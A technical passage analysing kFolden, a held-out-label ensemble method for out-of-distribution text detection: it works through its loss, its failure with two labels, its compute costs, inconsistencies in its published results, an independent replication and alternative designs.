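The sub-models can have any architecture. Li and colleagues used two older kinds of network and the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. The sub-models do not interact during training, so they can train one after another or on separate machines. Li and colleagues' released training program makes one folder per sub-model, then loads the best saved version of each for the final test.

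Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) had already used the zeros and the averaging for images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*.

Li and colleagues also combine kFolden with Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP. Each sub-model has its own feature vectors, so the ensemble produces k distances for each text. The paper gives no rule for combining them into a single score, so anyone reproducing this variant would have to choose a rule.

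### The training objective

Let f_i(x) be the k − 1 probabilities that sub-model i gives for text x, and let u be the uniform distribution, with 1/(k − 1) on each visible label. Sub-model i minimises

L_i = Σ_{texts with y ≠ i} −log f_i(x)_y + γ · Σ_{texts with y = i} KL(f_i(x), u)

The first sum is the cross-entropy loss over texts with visible labels. The loss for a text is 0.11 when the sub-model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives it 10%. The second sum is over the held-out texts and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The constant γ sets the weight of the second sum.

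Writing out the divergence from u shows what the second sum does:

KL(f, u) = Σ_j f_j · log(f_j / (1/(k − 1)))
= Σ_j f_j · log f_j + log(k − 1) · Σ_j f_j
= log(k − 1) − H(f)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. The entropy H(f) = −Σ_j f_j · log f_j is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has the same probability. Since log(k − 1) is constant, reducing the divergence is the same as raising the entropy.

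With four labels, each sub-model has three outputs, so the maximum entropy is log 3, or about 1.10. If a sub-model gives a held-out text probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is 0.80 and the penalty is 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30. The penalty is zero when the three probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when one label gets all the probability.

A side effect of this upper limit is that the penalty corrects the most overconfident outputs slowly. Its gradient on each logit is proportional to f_j · (log f_j + H(f)), which shrinks towards zero as the sub-model approaches certainty. For the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), this expression is only 0.09 for the top logit. If the arguments were reversed, giving KL(u, f), it would be f_j − 1/(k − 1), or 0.65. The slow correction may seldom matter in practice, because a new output layer usually starts with fairly even probabilities and the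 penalty applies from the first step.

### What γ trades off

At γ = 0 the held-out texts have no influence, so sub-model i is an ordinary classifier for k − 1 labels. Raising γ lowers its confidence on held-out texts, but can also lower its confidence on visible texts that resemble them.

Take the four news topics and a group of stories about the finances of football clubs. Suppose editors labelled half of them sports and half business, and that nothing in the text separates the two halves. The sub-model with sports held out must give all these stories the same output. The half labelled business push it towards certainty about business, and the half labelled sports push it towards equal thirds. If a is the probability of business and the other two labels share the rest, the loss is smallest when

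1/a = γ · log(2a / (1 − a))

At γ = 1, the solution gives business a probability of 68%. This rises to 84% at γ = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at γ = 0.1, so a small γ has almost no effect where held-out and visible texts overlap. Even at γ = 1, the probability stays well above 33% because cross-entropy grows without limit as the correct label's probability falls, while the penalty for certainty cannot exceed log 3.

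Li and colleagues restrict γ to values between 0 and 1 and choose it using validation data. They do not report the values they chose.

The effect of a given γ also depends on how many texts have the held-out label, because the objective sums losses over texts. With four equally common labels, the penalty applies to a quarter of the texts. With 150, it applies to only one text in 150, so very little of each sub-model's training teaches it to be uncertain, and a γ of at most 1 is too small to compensate.

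The same imbalance arises inside one ensemble when labels have unequal numbers of training texts. One task in the paper uses nine topics from the Reuters newswire, with 6,835 training texts, of which 2,817 are about company earnings and 175 are about corn. The penalty applies to 41% of the training texts for the sub-model with earnings held out, and to 2.6% for the one with corn held out.

### From one sub-model to an ensemble

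A single sub-model is not enough, because it cannot output its held-out label. With four equally common labels, its accuracy on ID texts can be at most 75%. On the nine Reuters topics, 1,087 of the 2,698 ID test texts are earnings reports, so the sub-model that holds out earnings can classify at most 60% of the test texts correctly. If its training has worked, it also has low confidence on the earnings reports, so a detector built on it alone would reject them as OOD.

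The other k − 1 sub-models do have an output for that label, and averaging lets them supply the answer. Writing f̃_i(x) for the output of sub-model i after the zero has gone in, the ensemble's output is

f̃(x) = (1/k) · (f̃_1(x) + … + f̃_k(x))

Each padded vector adds up to one, so the average does too. (The paper's own illustration of padding contains a slip. For k = 4 it gives sub-model 2 four outputs, which makes five entries after padding. There should be three outputs and four entries.)

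Every label gets a zero from one sub-model, so no label's average score can exceed (k − 1)/k. With four labels, the maximum is 75%, however clear the text, so an 80% threshold carried over from an ordinary classifier would reject everything. This limit does not by itself worsen AUROC or FPR95, but the average must be recalibrated before it can be used to estimate the probability that the label is correct.

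The MSP score also cannot fall below 1/k on a task with k labels, because the k probabilities add up to one. With five labels, the minimum is 0.2. Li and colleagues list six candidate thresholds for MSP, the highest of which is 0.2, so none of them could reject a text on a task with five labels or fewer, whether the probabilities came from kFolden or an ordinary classifier. AUROC does not depend on these thresholds, but the paper also reports the share of OOD texts that a tuned threshold accepts on Reuters tasks with two, three and five labels. Those shares are all well below 100%, so the experiments presumably used thresholds outside the list.

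### The ideal outputs

Suppose training succeeds completely. Each sub-model is certain and correct about its visible labels, and uniform on its held-out label and on anything unknown.

For an ID text with true label y, k − 1 sub-models give y a probability of 1, and the sub-model with y held out gives it 0, so the average for y is (k − 1)/k. The sub-model with y held out gives each other label 1/(k − 1), and the rest give those labels 0, so each other label's average is 1/(k(k − 1)).

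For an OOD text, each label gets 1/(k − 1) from the k − 1 sub-models that can see it. These add up to 1, and dividing by k gives 1/k. The gap between the two top scores is

(k − 1)/k − 1/k = (k − 2)/k

Here is the calculation for the four news topics, with a football match report as the ID text and the soup recipe as the OOD text. The entries are in the order world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology.

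| Held-out label | Padded output, match report | Padded output, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| World affairs | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Sports | (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Business | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) |
| Science and technology | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Average | (1/12, 3/4, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |

The match report scores 75% and the recipe 25%, so any threshold between those scores separates the two texts. The sub-model with sports held out gives the same output for both, as it was trained to do, and the other three sub-models distinguish them.

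The sub-model with sports held out doesn't affect the match report's score. Its entry for sports is always zero, so the 75% comes from the three sub-models that trained on sports as a visible label. Training a sub-model to be uncertain about its held-out texts therefore doesn't raise the scores of known texts. It can improve detection only by lowering the scores of OOD texts, which requires the uncertainty to carry over to texts that no sub-model trained on.

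The objective doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the recipe mentions temperatures and quantities, and the three sub-models with a science label each give science and technology 80% and split the rest evenly, while the fourth sub-model is uniform. The average for science and technology is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/4, or 60%. This is no more cautious than the 80% from an ordinary ensemble whose members all give 80%, because the highest possible average is now 75% instead of 100%, and 60 is the same fraction of 75 as 80 is of 100. When the sub-models that have a label agree on its probability, padding and averaging only change the scale, so any real improvement has to come from the probabilities that individual sub-models give the recipe.

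An ID text can also score low because its label is uncertain. For one of the stories about a football club's finances, with γ = 1, the two sub-models trained on both sports and business assign 50% to each. The sub-model with either label held out assigns 68% to the other. Each label therefore averages (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.68 + 0)/4, or 42%, so a threshold of 50% would reject this story and accept the recipe. Like MSP, kFolden gives low scores both to texts with uncertain labels and to unfamiliar texts, which suits selective prediction better than pure OOD detection.

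### Two labels

With k = 2, the ideal gap, (k − 2)/k, is zero, and the sub-models also cannot learn. Each has one visible label and therefore one output. Softmax over a single logit z is exp(z)/exp(z), which equals 1 for every text. The cross-entropy is −log 1 = 0, and the penalty is log 1 − H(f) = 0. Both parts of the loss are zero whatever the network's weights, so they provide no gradient for training.

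With two labels, the padded outputs are always (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their average is always (0.5, 0.5). Every text ties between the two labels and gets the same score. The method as written can therefore neither classify texts nor detect out-of-distribution ones, so Chen and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison on two-label tasks.

The kFolden paper nevertheless reports results for a two-label task. The training set has 1,615 Reuters texts about acquisitions and 2,817 about company earnings, and texts on the other eight topics are treated as OOD. At a tuned threshold, kFolden with RoBERTa accepts 56.8% of the OOD texts, and its AUPR is 97.8%. Neither figure is possible if every score is 0.5, because a threshold would then accept all the OOD texts or none, and AUPR would equal the positive class's share of the test set. The test set has 1,806 ID and 981 OOD texts, so AUPR would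 be 35% with OOD as the positive class and 65% with ID.

The experiment must therefore have departed from the published equations in some way, but the paper doesn't mention this. The instructions included with Li and colleagues' code define k as the number of ID labels and give no exception for when there are only two.

One possible change is to give each sub-model an output for its held-out label too, and to train it towards equal probabilities over all k labels on held-out texts. With two labels, an ID text would ideally get (1, 0) from one sub-model and (0.5, 0.5) from the other. The average probability for the true label would then be 75%, compared with 50% for each label on an OOD text. In general, the ideal gap would become ((k − 1)/k)², which is larger than (k − 2)/k for every k. Li and colleagues' two-label figures are not evidence about the algorithm in the paper, whether they made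 this change or a different one.

The method therefore needs at least three labels. With three, each sub-model is a two-way classifier, and the ideal scores are fairly close together, at 67% for an ID text and 33% for an OOD text.

### Computing cost

Each sub-model is as large as an ordinary classifier and trains on the same number of texts, because texts with the held-out label stay in the training set. kFolden therefore needs about k times as much compute to train and run as one classifier, and about k times as much storage space.

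Xu and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of BERT-base, a model about as large as RoBERTa-base, takes about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports that a text classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, has 67.0 million parameters. At four bytes each, they take up 268 MB of storage. Multiplying the training time and storage by k gives the following estimates.

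| Labels (k) | Training time, BERT-base | Weights, DistilBERT | Passes per text | Ideal ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 1.1 GB | 4 | 75% and 25% |
| 10 | 2.5 hours | 2.7 GB | 10 | 90% and 10% |
| 20 | 5 hours | 5.4 GB | 20 | 95% and 5% |
| 150 | 37.5 hours | 40.2 GB | 150 | 99.3% and 0.7% |

The training times are based on 15 minutes per sub-model, regardless of the number of labels. But more labels usually mean more training texts, so each sub-model takes longer to train. At a fixed number of texts per label, total training time grows with the square of k, the number of labels. With 100 texts per label, a four-label task has 400 texts, so its four sub-models process 1,600 texts in one pass. A 150-label task has 15,000 texts, so its 150 sub-models process 2.25 million, about 1,400 times as many.

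Memory is less of a problem during training, when only one sub-model needs to be on the card at a time, than in a deployed detector, which needs all of them for every text. The 12 GB card could hold the weights of the four- or ten-label ensemble, but not of the 150-label one. With BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, 150 sub-models would take up 66 GB. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would halve the memory needed for the weights. A service could also load the sub-models one after another, but it would have to reload them for every batch of texts.

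Running time depends on the hardware. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, four passes in sequence take 40 milliseconds and 150 take 1.5 seconds. Running the sub-models in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation. Every text, even an easy one, must go through all k sub-models because the score depends on the average of their outputs.

Each member of an ordinary ensemble takes as much computation as a kFolden sub-model, but developers can choose to train five members whether the task has four labels or 150. kFolden needs one sub-model per label. When a new label is added, developers must train a new sub-model, and also add an output to every existing one and train it further. Holding out labels in groups would allow fewer sub-models than labels, as in the image method of Vyas and colleagues, which uses five models for 100 classes.

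The extra computation also complicates comparisons with a single classifier. Ordinary ensembles often beat a single classifier too, so any improvement could come from averaging alone. Li and colleagues also ran ordinary ensembles with k members to separate the effect of averaging from that of holding out labels.

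## How well the held-out-label ensemble works

In Li and colleagues' experiments, kFolden beats a single classifier in almost every comparison. Its AUROC is on average half a percentage point higher than that of an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

### The original tests

Li and colleagues built seven tests from four public collections: newsgroup posts, Reuters newswire reports, AG News articles and questions from Yahoo! Answers.

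| Test | Training and ID texts | OOD texts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups-6S | 11 newsgroups under 6 broad subjects | 9 other newsgroups under the same subjects | Non-semantic |
| AGNews-EXT | AG News, 4 topics | Other AG Corpus articles on the same topics | Non-semantic |
| Yahoo-AGNews-five | Yahoo! Answers, 5 topics | News articles on much the same topics | Non-semantic |
| Reuters-7K-3L | 7 newswire topics | 3 other newswire topics | Semantic |
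| AGNews-FL | AG News, 4 topics | Similar categories, such as "U.S." and "Europe" | Semantic |
| AGNews-FM | AG News, 4 topics | More distinct categories, such as "Health" | Semantic |
| Yahoo!Answers-FM | Yahoo! Answers, 5 topics | 5 other topics from the same site | Semantic |

In the newsgroup test, for example, the classifier learns the subject "recreation" from posts about cars and motorcycles. Posts about baseball and hockey count as OOD, even though their correct label is still "recreation".

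The four kinds of classifier were a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional recurrent network (BiLSTM), BERT and RoBERTa.

### Holding out labels or just averaging

Averaging alone can help a good deal. In image experiments, *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that independently trained classifiers varied widely in how well they detected OOD inputs, and that combining them brought substantial improvements. These are the AUROCs for RoBERTa, with MSP as the score:

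| Test | One classifier | Ordinary ensemble | kFolden | kFolden minus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups-6S | 57.41 | 58.00 | 58.35 | +0.35 |
| AGNews-EXT | 52.75 | 53.91 | 53.87 | −0.04 |
| Yahoo-AGNews-five | 84.98 | 85.01 | 85.61 | +0.60 |
| Reuters-7K-3L | 67.37 | 69.31 | 69.70 | +0.39 |
| AGNews-FL | 65.52 | 65.81 | 66.29 | +0.48 |
| AGNews-FM | 82.53 | 82.85 | 83.61 | +0.76 |
| Yahoo!Answers-FM | 83.81 | 84.78 | 85.50 | +0.72 |
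| Mean | 70.62 | 71.38 | 71.85 | +0.47 |

kFolden's mean lead over one classifier is 1.22 points. The ordinary ensemble gets 0.76 of those points without holding out any label, so averaging accounts for roughly three-fifths of the improvement.

The remaining 0.47-point advantage over the ordinary ensemble is larger on semantic shift, as expected from the method's design. It averages 0.59 points on the four semantic tests and 0.30 on the three non-semantic ones. Li and colleagues also observe that kFolden helps more with semantic shift, and they credit the training procedure. On AGNews-EXT, every method performs close to chance, perhaps because AG News is a subset of the AG Corpus, which also supplies the OOD articles.

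The results are similar on TNR@95TPR, which averages 55.0% for the ordinary ensemble and 55.7% for kFolden, though kFolden does slightly worse on 20Newsgroups-6S and Yahoo!Answers-FM. If the 95% refers to ID texts, kFolden detects about seven more of every 1,000 OOD texts on average than the ensemble does.

kFolden is also more accurate than the ordinary ensemble on ID texts in all seven tests, by 0.60 points on average. This is surprising, because only k − 1 of its sub-models can vote for any given label. The penalty on held-out texts may act as a general regulariser that makes each sub-model a slightly better classifier. In that case, some of the gain in detection could come from better classification instead of any particular skill at recognising unknown texts.

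Li and colleagues write that kFolden improves on ordinary ensembles of the other three kinds of classifier, but their tables include ordinary ensembles only for RoBERTa. kFolden has a higher AUROC than a single classifier in 20 of 21 cases. The average gain is 0.8 points for the CNN, 1.5 for the BiLSTM and 1.1 for BERT, though averaging predictions may again account for much of it. The choice of classifier matters more than either kind of ensemble, since replacing a single CNN with a single RoBERTa adds 4.1 points on average.

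### Adding Mahalanobis distance

kFolden does better with Mahalanobis distance than with MSP. On the first six tests in the table, the change of score adds between 0.6 points (AGNews-FL) and 2.2 points (AGNews-EXT) to its AUROC. The ordinary ensemble gains between 0.4 and 1.8 points from the same change. kFolden stays ahead on all six, by 0.79 points on average, although 20Newsgroups-6S contributes a good deal of that with a lead of 1.62.

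The original results are therefore somewhat more favourable to kFolden than the MSP comparison alone suggests. In the same results, a single RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance beats kFolden with MSP on AGNews-EXT and Yahoo-AGNews-five. A single RoBERTa that combines Mahalanobis distance with repeated dropout passes beats kFolden with MSP on four of the seven tests, and needs only one training run.

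Temperature scaling also raises kFolden's AUROC by up to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues give no result for an ordinary ensemble with scaling, so their results don't show whether kFolden benefits more.

### More unknown labels

A further experiment varied how many of ten Reuters topics were unknown. Here Li and colleagues report the share of OOD texts that RoBERTa accepted at a threshold tuned on validation data:

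| Known and unknown topics | One classifier | Dropout | kFolden | kFolden with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 36.61 | 32.74 | 30.63 | 29.75 |
| 6 and 4 | 36.26 | 36.13 | 35.76 | 35.49 |
| 5 and 5 | 42.83 | 41.36 | 40.99 | 40.76 |
| 3 and 7 | 46.27 | 45.89 | 44.82 | 43.69 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.14 | 57.62 | 56.80 | 56.06 |

kFolden accepts fewer OOD texts than dropout in every row, but the experiment has no ordinary ensemble. It also doesn't show how many ID texts each method rejected at its threshold. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate without any improvement in the ranking of texts.

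The error rate generally rises as more topics become unknown, but each added unknown topic also leaves the classifier with fewer labels and less training text, and kFolden with fewer sub-models. kFolden's AUPR rises from 81.5% with one unknown topic to 97.8% with eight. Some increase is expected, because OOD is the positive class and its share of the test set grows from 3% to 35%.

Three of the rows need particular caution. The published algorithm could not have produced the results in the two-label row. In the row with one unknown topic, the OOD test set consists of 89 reports about shipping. Each report is worth 1.1 percentage points, so kFolden's lead over dropout is about two reports. None of the four rates in that row corresponds to a whole number of reports out of 89, so they may be averages over several runs, or the test set may have had a different size. In the row with five unknown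 topics, the published list of OOD texts includes three topics that were also in training. If the list is correct, 459 of the 704 "unknown" texts had known labels.

### How precise the gains are

Li and colleagues give no standard deviation or standard error for any result, and they don't state how many times they trained each model. Their instructions for reproducing the tables are to run one script per model, with no mention of random seeds.

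In *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) tested how sensitive OOD results are to details such as the random seed and the split between training and test data. They found, for both images and text, that these details may significantly change OOD detection while leaving ID accuracy the same. So even when accuracy is stable, a difference as small as half a point in AUROC might disappear after retraining.

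The choice of test texts also adds uncertainty. According to the paper's dataset summary, 20Newsgroups-6S has 800 ID and 800 OOD test texts. With samples of that size, the standard error of an AUROC near 58% is about 1.4 points, by a common approximation. The standard error of the difference between two methods is smaller because both score the same texts, but calculating it would require the individual scores.

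kFolden has a higher AUROC than the ordinary ensemble in six of the seven comparisons, and this consistency is better evidence than any single difference. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, kFolden would win at least six about 6% of the time. However, the comparisons are not independent, because three use models trained on AG News and two use models trained on the same five Yahoo! topics.

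Some of the published figures also contradict one another. On 20Newsgroups-6S, kFolden with Mahalanobis distance has a TNR@95TPR of 63.44%, which means that 95% of ID texts score higher than 63.44% of OOD texts. The AUROC, which is the share of ID-OOD pairs in the right order, should therefore be at least 0.95 × 63.44%, or 60.3%, but the table gives 60.04%. (The minimum is the same if the 95% refers to OOD texts.) The other three Mahalanobis results on this test set, including the ordinary ensemble's, are impossible for the same reason, so kFolden's lead of 1.62 points there is based on two figures that cannot both be correct.

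AGNews-FM has a similar problem. Its reported AUPR is 60.88%, but its test set contains equal numbers of ID and OOD texts, so an AUROC of 83.61% requires an AUPR of at least about 67%.

A single RoBERTa classifies 82.5% of ID texts correctly on Yahoo-AGNews-five and 94.7% on Yahoo!Answers-FM, which is also puzzling because the two tasks should be about equally hard. Both train on the same five topics from the same site, with 675,000 and 680,000 texts. None of these discrepancies shows a bias towards kFolden, and some may be clerical errors. But an unexplained difference of 12 points between nearly identical tasks makes it hard to put much weight on a gain of 0.47.

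### An independent test

Xu and colleagues used kFolden as one of the baselines for their own method, which trains on generated text. They used BERT-base and four datasets: TREC-10 (questions sorted by the kind of answer they need), AGNews (news sorted by topic), Emotion (tweets sorted by emotion), and TACRED (sentences sorted by the relation between two named entities, such as people or organisations). They made 14 splits by removing different labels from training and using texts with those labels as the OOD test. Five splits came from TREC-10, four each from AGNews and Emotion, and one from TACRED.

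The table shows means over five seeds, with standard errors. The plain classifier uses MSP.

| Dataset | Known labels | AUROC, plain | AUROC, kFolden | AUAC, plain | AUAC, kFolden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 4 | 76.6 ± 4.4 | 84.7 ± 2.0 | 89.2 ± 2.2 | 93.5 ± 0.6 |
| AGNews | 3 | 76.4 ± 1.0 | 72.5 ± 2.2 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 1.6 |
| Emotion | 3 | 85.0 ± 2.4 | 85.3 ± 1.8 | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 90.6 ± 0.9 |
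| TACRED | 6 | 46.3 ± 0.1 | 53.1 ± 6.2 | 89.6 ± 0.1 | 84.9 ± 3.5 |
| Mean | | 71.1 | 73.9 | 89.3 | 88.7 |

kFolden is clearly ahead on TREC-10, behind on AGNews and level on Emotion. Its advantage on TACRED takes it from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. These differences are much larger than those in the original experiments, in both directions, but so is the visible uncertainty. On TREC-10, the standard error of the 8.1-point difference in AUROC is about √(4.4² + 2.0²), or 4.8, if the errors of the two means are independent. The difference is thus 1.7 standard errors. None of the other differences in AUROC or AUAC reaches two standard errors.

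Xu and colleagues did not run an ordinary ensemble for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of holding out labels from that of averaging. This matters most on TREC-10, where the training sets have only about 2,800 questions and the plain classifier's results vary widely between seeds. Averaging four unstable classifiers might have produced much of the gain there.

The AGNews result is the hardest to reconcile with the original paper, where kFolden with BERT beat a single BERT by 0.6 points on AGNews-FL and 0.7 on AGNews-FM. One difference is that Li and colleagues trained on all four AG News topics and took OOD articles from elsewhere in the AG Corpus, while Xu and colleagues removed one of the four topics, leaving three known labels and sub-models with only two outputs each. kFolden made no clear gain on either dataset with three known labels, and its larger AUROC gains were on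 the datasets with four and six. This pattern is consistent with the gap between ideal ID and OOD scores being narrower when k is small, but four datasets that also differ in size and subject can't establish that the number of labels is the cause.

kFolden might also have done better with a different value of γ, the weight on the held-out texts. Xu and colleagues took their settings from the original papers where possible and did no tuning of their own, but Li and colleagues published only a range for γ.

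### Why the two averages disagree

kFolden has the higher mean AUROC but the lower mean AUAC because of its accuracy on TACRED. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues report how accurately each method labels ID texts:

| Dataset | Plain classifier | kFolden |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| AGNews | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Emotion | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| TACRED | 95.0 | 88.3 |

On TACRED, kFolden separates known from unknown relations slightly better than the plain classifier but mislabels many more of the known ones, which lowers its AUAC but not its AUROC. Without TACRED, its mean AUAC would be 90.0%, compared with 89.1% for the plain classifier.

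Accuracy strongly affects AUAC on TACRED because most of the test examples must be ID. The appendix gives the OOD share as about 80%, but that can't be right. If 20% of examples were ID, even a perfect classifier with a perfect ranking would have an AUAC of only 52% (0.2 + 0.2 · ln 5). The plain classifier has 89.6%, even though its ranking is slightly worse than chance.

Xu and colleagues don't explain why kFolden's accuracy fell. The ensembles may have assigned every text to the most common label. That would explain why the 88.3% accuracy has a standard error of 0.0 over five seeds, although the AUROC from the same models has a standard error of 6.2. Such a failure is conceivable because TACRED has very unequal classes, and class sizes affect how strongly the penalty acts on each sub-model. Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

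The loss on TACRED also qualifies the claim by Li and colleagues that kFolden improves detection while "maintaining improved in-domain classification accuracy". The claim holds in all of their own RoBERTa comparisons, but in the independent test kFolden was never more accurate than a single classifier, despite having several times as many parameters.

Later comparisons have done little to resolve the disagreement, partly because kFolden often falls outside their scope. Baran and colleagues restricted their benchmark to detectors that require no changes to the model, which excludes kFolden because it has its own training procedure. Li and colleagues ran the ordinary ensemble but did not report variation between runs, while Xu and colleagues reported variation but did not run the ordinary ensemble. An experiment that did both would take little compute. For a four-label task, training each ensemble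 with five seeds would take 40 runs, or about ten hours at 15 minutes per run.

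## Other ways to use held-out labels

kFolden needs a sub-model for every label, and when there are many labels, few of each sub-model's training texts have the held-out one. Other designs avoid both problems. Developers can hold out labels in groups, change the held-out labels from one round of training to the next, or remove the correct answer from a list of options. They can also leave the classifier as it is and use held-out labels only to choose a detector's settings.

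| Design | What is held out | What training aims for | What runs at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| kFolden | One label per sub-model | Even probabilities on that label's texts | All k sub-models |
| Groups | Several labels per classifier | Higher entropy on held-out inputs than on visible ones | All K classifiers |
| Episodes | A few labels, redrawn each round | Even probabilities, or low similarity to every known label | One model |
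| Excluded answer | The correct option for one text | The answer "out of scope" | A language model, usually behind a small classifier |
| Detector tuning | M labels, absent from training | Good detector settings | The ordinary classifier and its detector |

### Groups of labels and an entropy margin

Vyas and colleagues split N image classes at random into K groups and train K classifiers, each with a different group held out. With 100 classes and K = 5, each classifier has 80 outputs and treats images from the other 20 classes as unknown. Each class is held out from only one classifier, so the other four can still recognise it.

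On a text task with 150 equally common labels, splitting the labels into five groups would make a fifth of the training texts unknown to each classifier. At 15 minutes per classifier, training all five would take 1.25 hours, compared with 37.5 hours for 150 sub-models.

The loss for each classifier is

L = (mean cross-entropy on visible images) + β · max(0, m + H_vis − H_held)

H_vis and H_held are the average entropies of the outputs on visible and held-out images, β is a weight, and m is the margin, which Vyas and colleagues set to 0.4. If H_vis is 0.3 and H_held is 0.5, the second term is β times 0.2. Once H_held reaches 0.7, the term is zero and only the cross-entropy affects training. An entropy of 0.7 is a modest requirement, since the maximum with 80 outputs is log 80, or about 4.4. kFolden's penalty, by contrast, reaches zero only when the output is completely even.

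The paper reports that maximising entropy on the held-out images led to overfitting, and compares three losses for ensembles of five classifiers:

| Treatment of held-out images | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Give them an extra label | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| Maximise the entropy difference | 88.3 | 73.0 |
| Require a margin of 0.4 | 95.7 | 80.0 |

The margin may do better because held-out inputs often resemble visible ones, like the football-finance stories labelled half sports and half business. If sports is held out, a network must memorise incidental details to give even probabilities to the stories labelled sports and confident ones to those labelled business. With a margin, it can leave some held-out inputs with uneven probabilities, as long as the average gap is large enough. kFolden might also benefit from a margin, but this comparison covers only one image dataset,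 and Vyas and colleagues also used its OOD images to choose settings and to decide which version of each network to save.

The detection score also differs from kFolden's. For each classifier, it adds the top probability to the negative entropy, both computed at a temperature of 1,000, and then averages these sums over the classifiers. kFolden averages the probabilities first, so disagreement between its sub-models lowers its score. With the sums averaged instead, five classifiers that each favor a different label score as high as five that agree, if they are equally confident.

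Before scoring, the detector also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the output's entropy. This lowers entropy more for known classes than for unknown ones, which widens the gap between them. The change reduced FPR95 from 53.5% to 23.0%. Words can't be altered by small amounts, so a text version would have to shift the word vectors instead, and might not gain as much.

On a resized version of TinyImageNet, the ensemble had an FPR95 of 20.5%, compared with 44.3% for ODIN, the earlier image detector. It did much worse on random noise. With one architecture, it accepted 99.9% of uniform-noise images, while ODIN accepted 0.1%. The published tables compare the five-network ensemble with a single network but not with an ordinary ensemble, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from holding out classes and how much from averaging.

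Detection improved when the number of groups rose from three to five, but not beyond that. FPR95 was 32.4% with three groups, 23.0% with five, 28.7% with ten and 23.9% with twenty. In a separate test, repeating the random split into five groups gave a standard deviation of 4.2 points on the resized TinyImageNet images, so the differences between five, ten and twenty may be due to chance. Which classes were grouped together had a larger effect. When Vyas and colleagues deliberately spread similar classes across the five groups, FPR95 rose to 40.2%.

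### Training in episodes

An ensemble keeps a separate network for each choice of held-out labels. Episodic training instead changes the choice as training proceeds, and produces one network. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, call their version PEELER. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, six classes are available for training. Each episode randomly picks two of them as unknown and four as known, and there are 10,000 episodes. The loss is

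L = Σ_{known} −log p(y|x) − λ · Σ_{unknown} H(p(x))

with λ = 0.5. The second term has the same aim as kFolden's penalty.

One network can learn to recognise a label in one episode and to be uncertain about it in the next, because the softmax in each episode covers only that episode's known labels. Suppose each of the four news labels has a centre, and the logit for a label is minus the squared distance to its centre. A match report has a squared distance of 1 from the sports centre and 9 from each of the others. When sports is a known label, softmax gives it 99.9%. When sports is held out, the same feature vector gives each of the other three labels a third, which is the maximum entropy.

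But no episode combines the full list of labels with an input that fits none of them, so low confidence on the recipe still depends on the training generalizing to new kinds of text.

The results separate the entropy term from the other changes. These are AUROCs for detecting unseen classes:

| Network and data | Ordinary softmax | Distance to class centres | Adding a separate variance for each class | Adding the entropy term |
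|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-18, miniImageNet | 76.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 |

The entropy term adds between 0.9 and 1.6 points, less than a fifth of the total improvement over softmax in each row. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the ordinary output layer with distances to class centres. But every version uses a single network, so the entropy term's gain can't come from averaging several networks, as it might in kFolden.

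The entropy term helped more when each known class had only one or five examples. In that setting, Liu and colleagues trained on episodes drawn from 64 classes and tested on 20 new ones. With a separate variance for each class, the term raised AUROC from 58.7% to 61.7% for one example per class, and from 66.5% to 69.9% for five. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of 0.6 or 0.7 points. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

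### Episodes for text

*Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2019) extends episodes to text, but draws its simulated unknowns from a different task instead of a held-out label. One of its datasets consists of Amazon reviews, and each product category is a separate task. An episode might use book reviews as known texts and app reviews as unknown ones. Both tasks have the labels positive and negative, so the shift is non-semantic.

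After training on 13 categories, the model is applied to a new category using 100 labelled reviews per label, with no further training. The original 13 categories count as external data because they are outside the new classifier's labelled set.

For each label, the model averages the vectors of the example texts to get a prototype. It then measures the similarity F between a text and each prototype on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides the usual classification loss, training uses two penalties:

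- max(0, F(x_unknown, nearest prototype) − 0.4)
- max(0, 0.8 − F(x_known, correct prototype))

An app review with a similarity of 0.7 to the nearest book-review prototype gets a penalty of 0.3, and a book review with a similarity of 0.75 to its own prototype gets a penalty of 0.05. These penalties depend on the similarity itself, whereas softmax entropy depends only on how the labels' scores compare with one another. The method therefore works with two labels, while kFolden's published algorithm fails.

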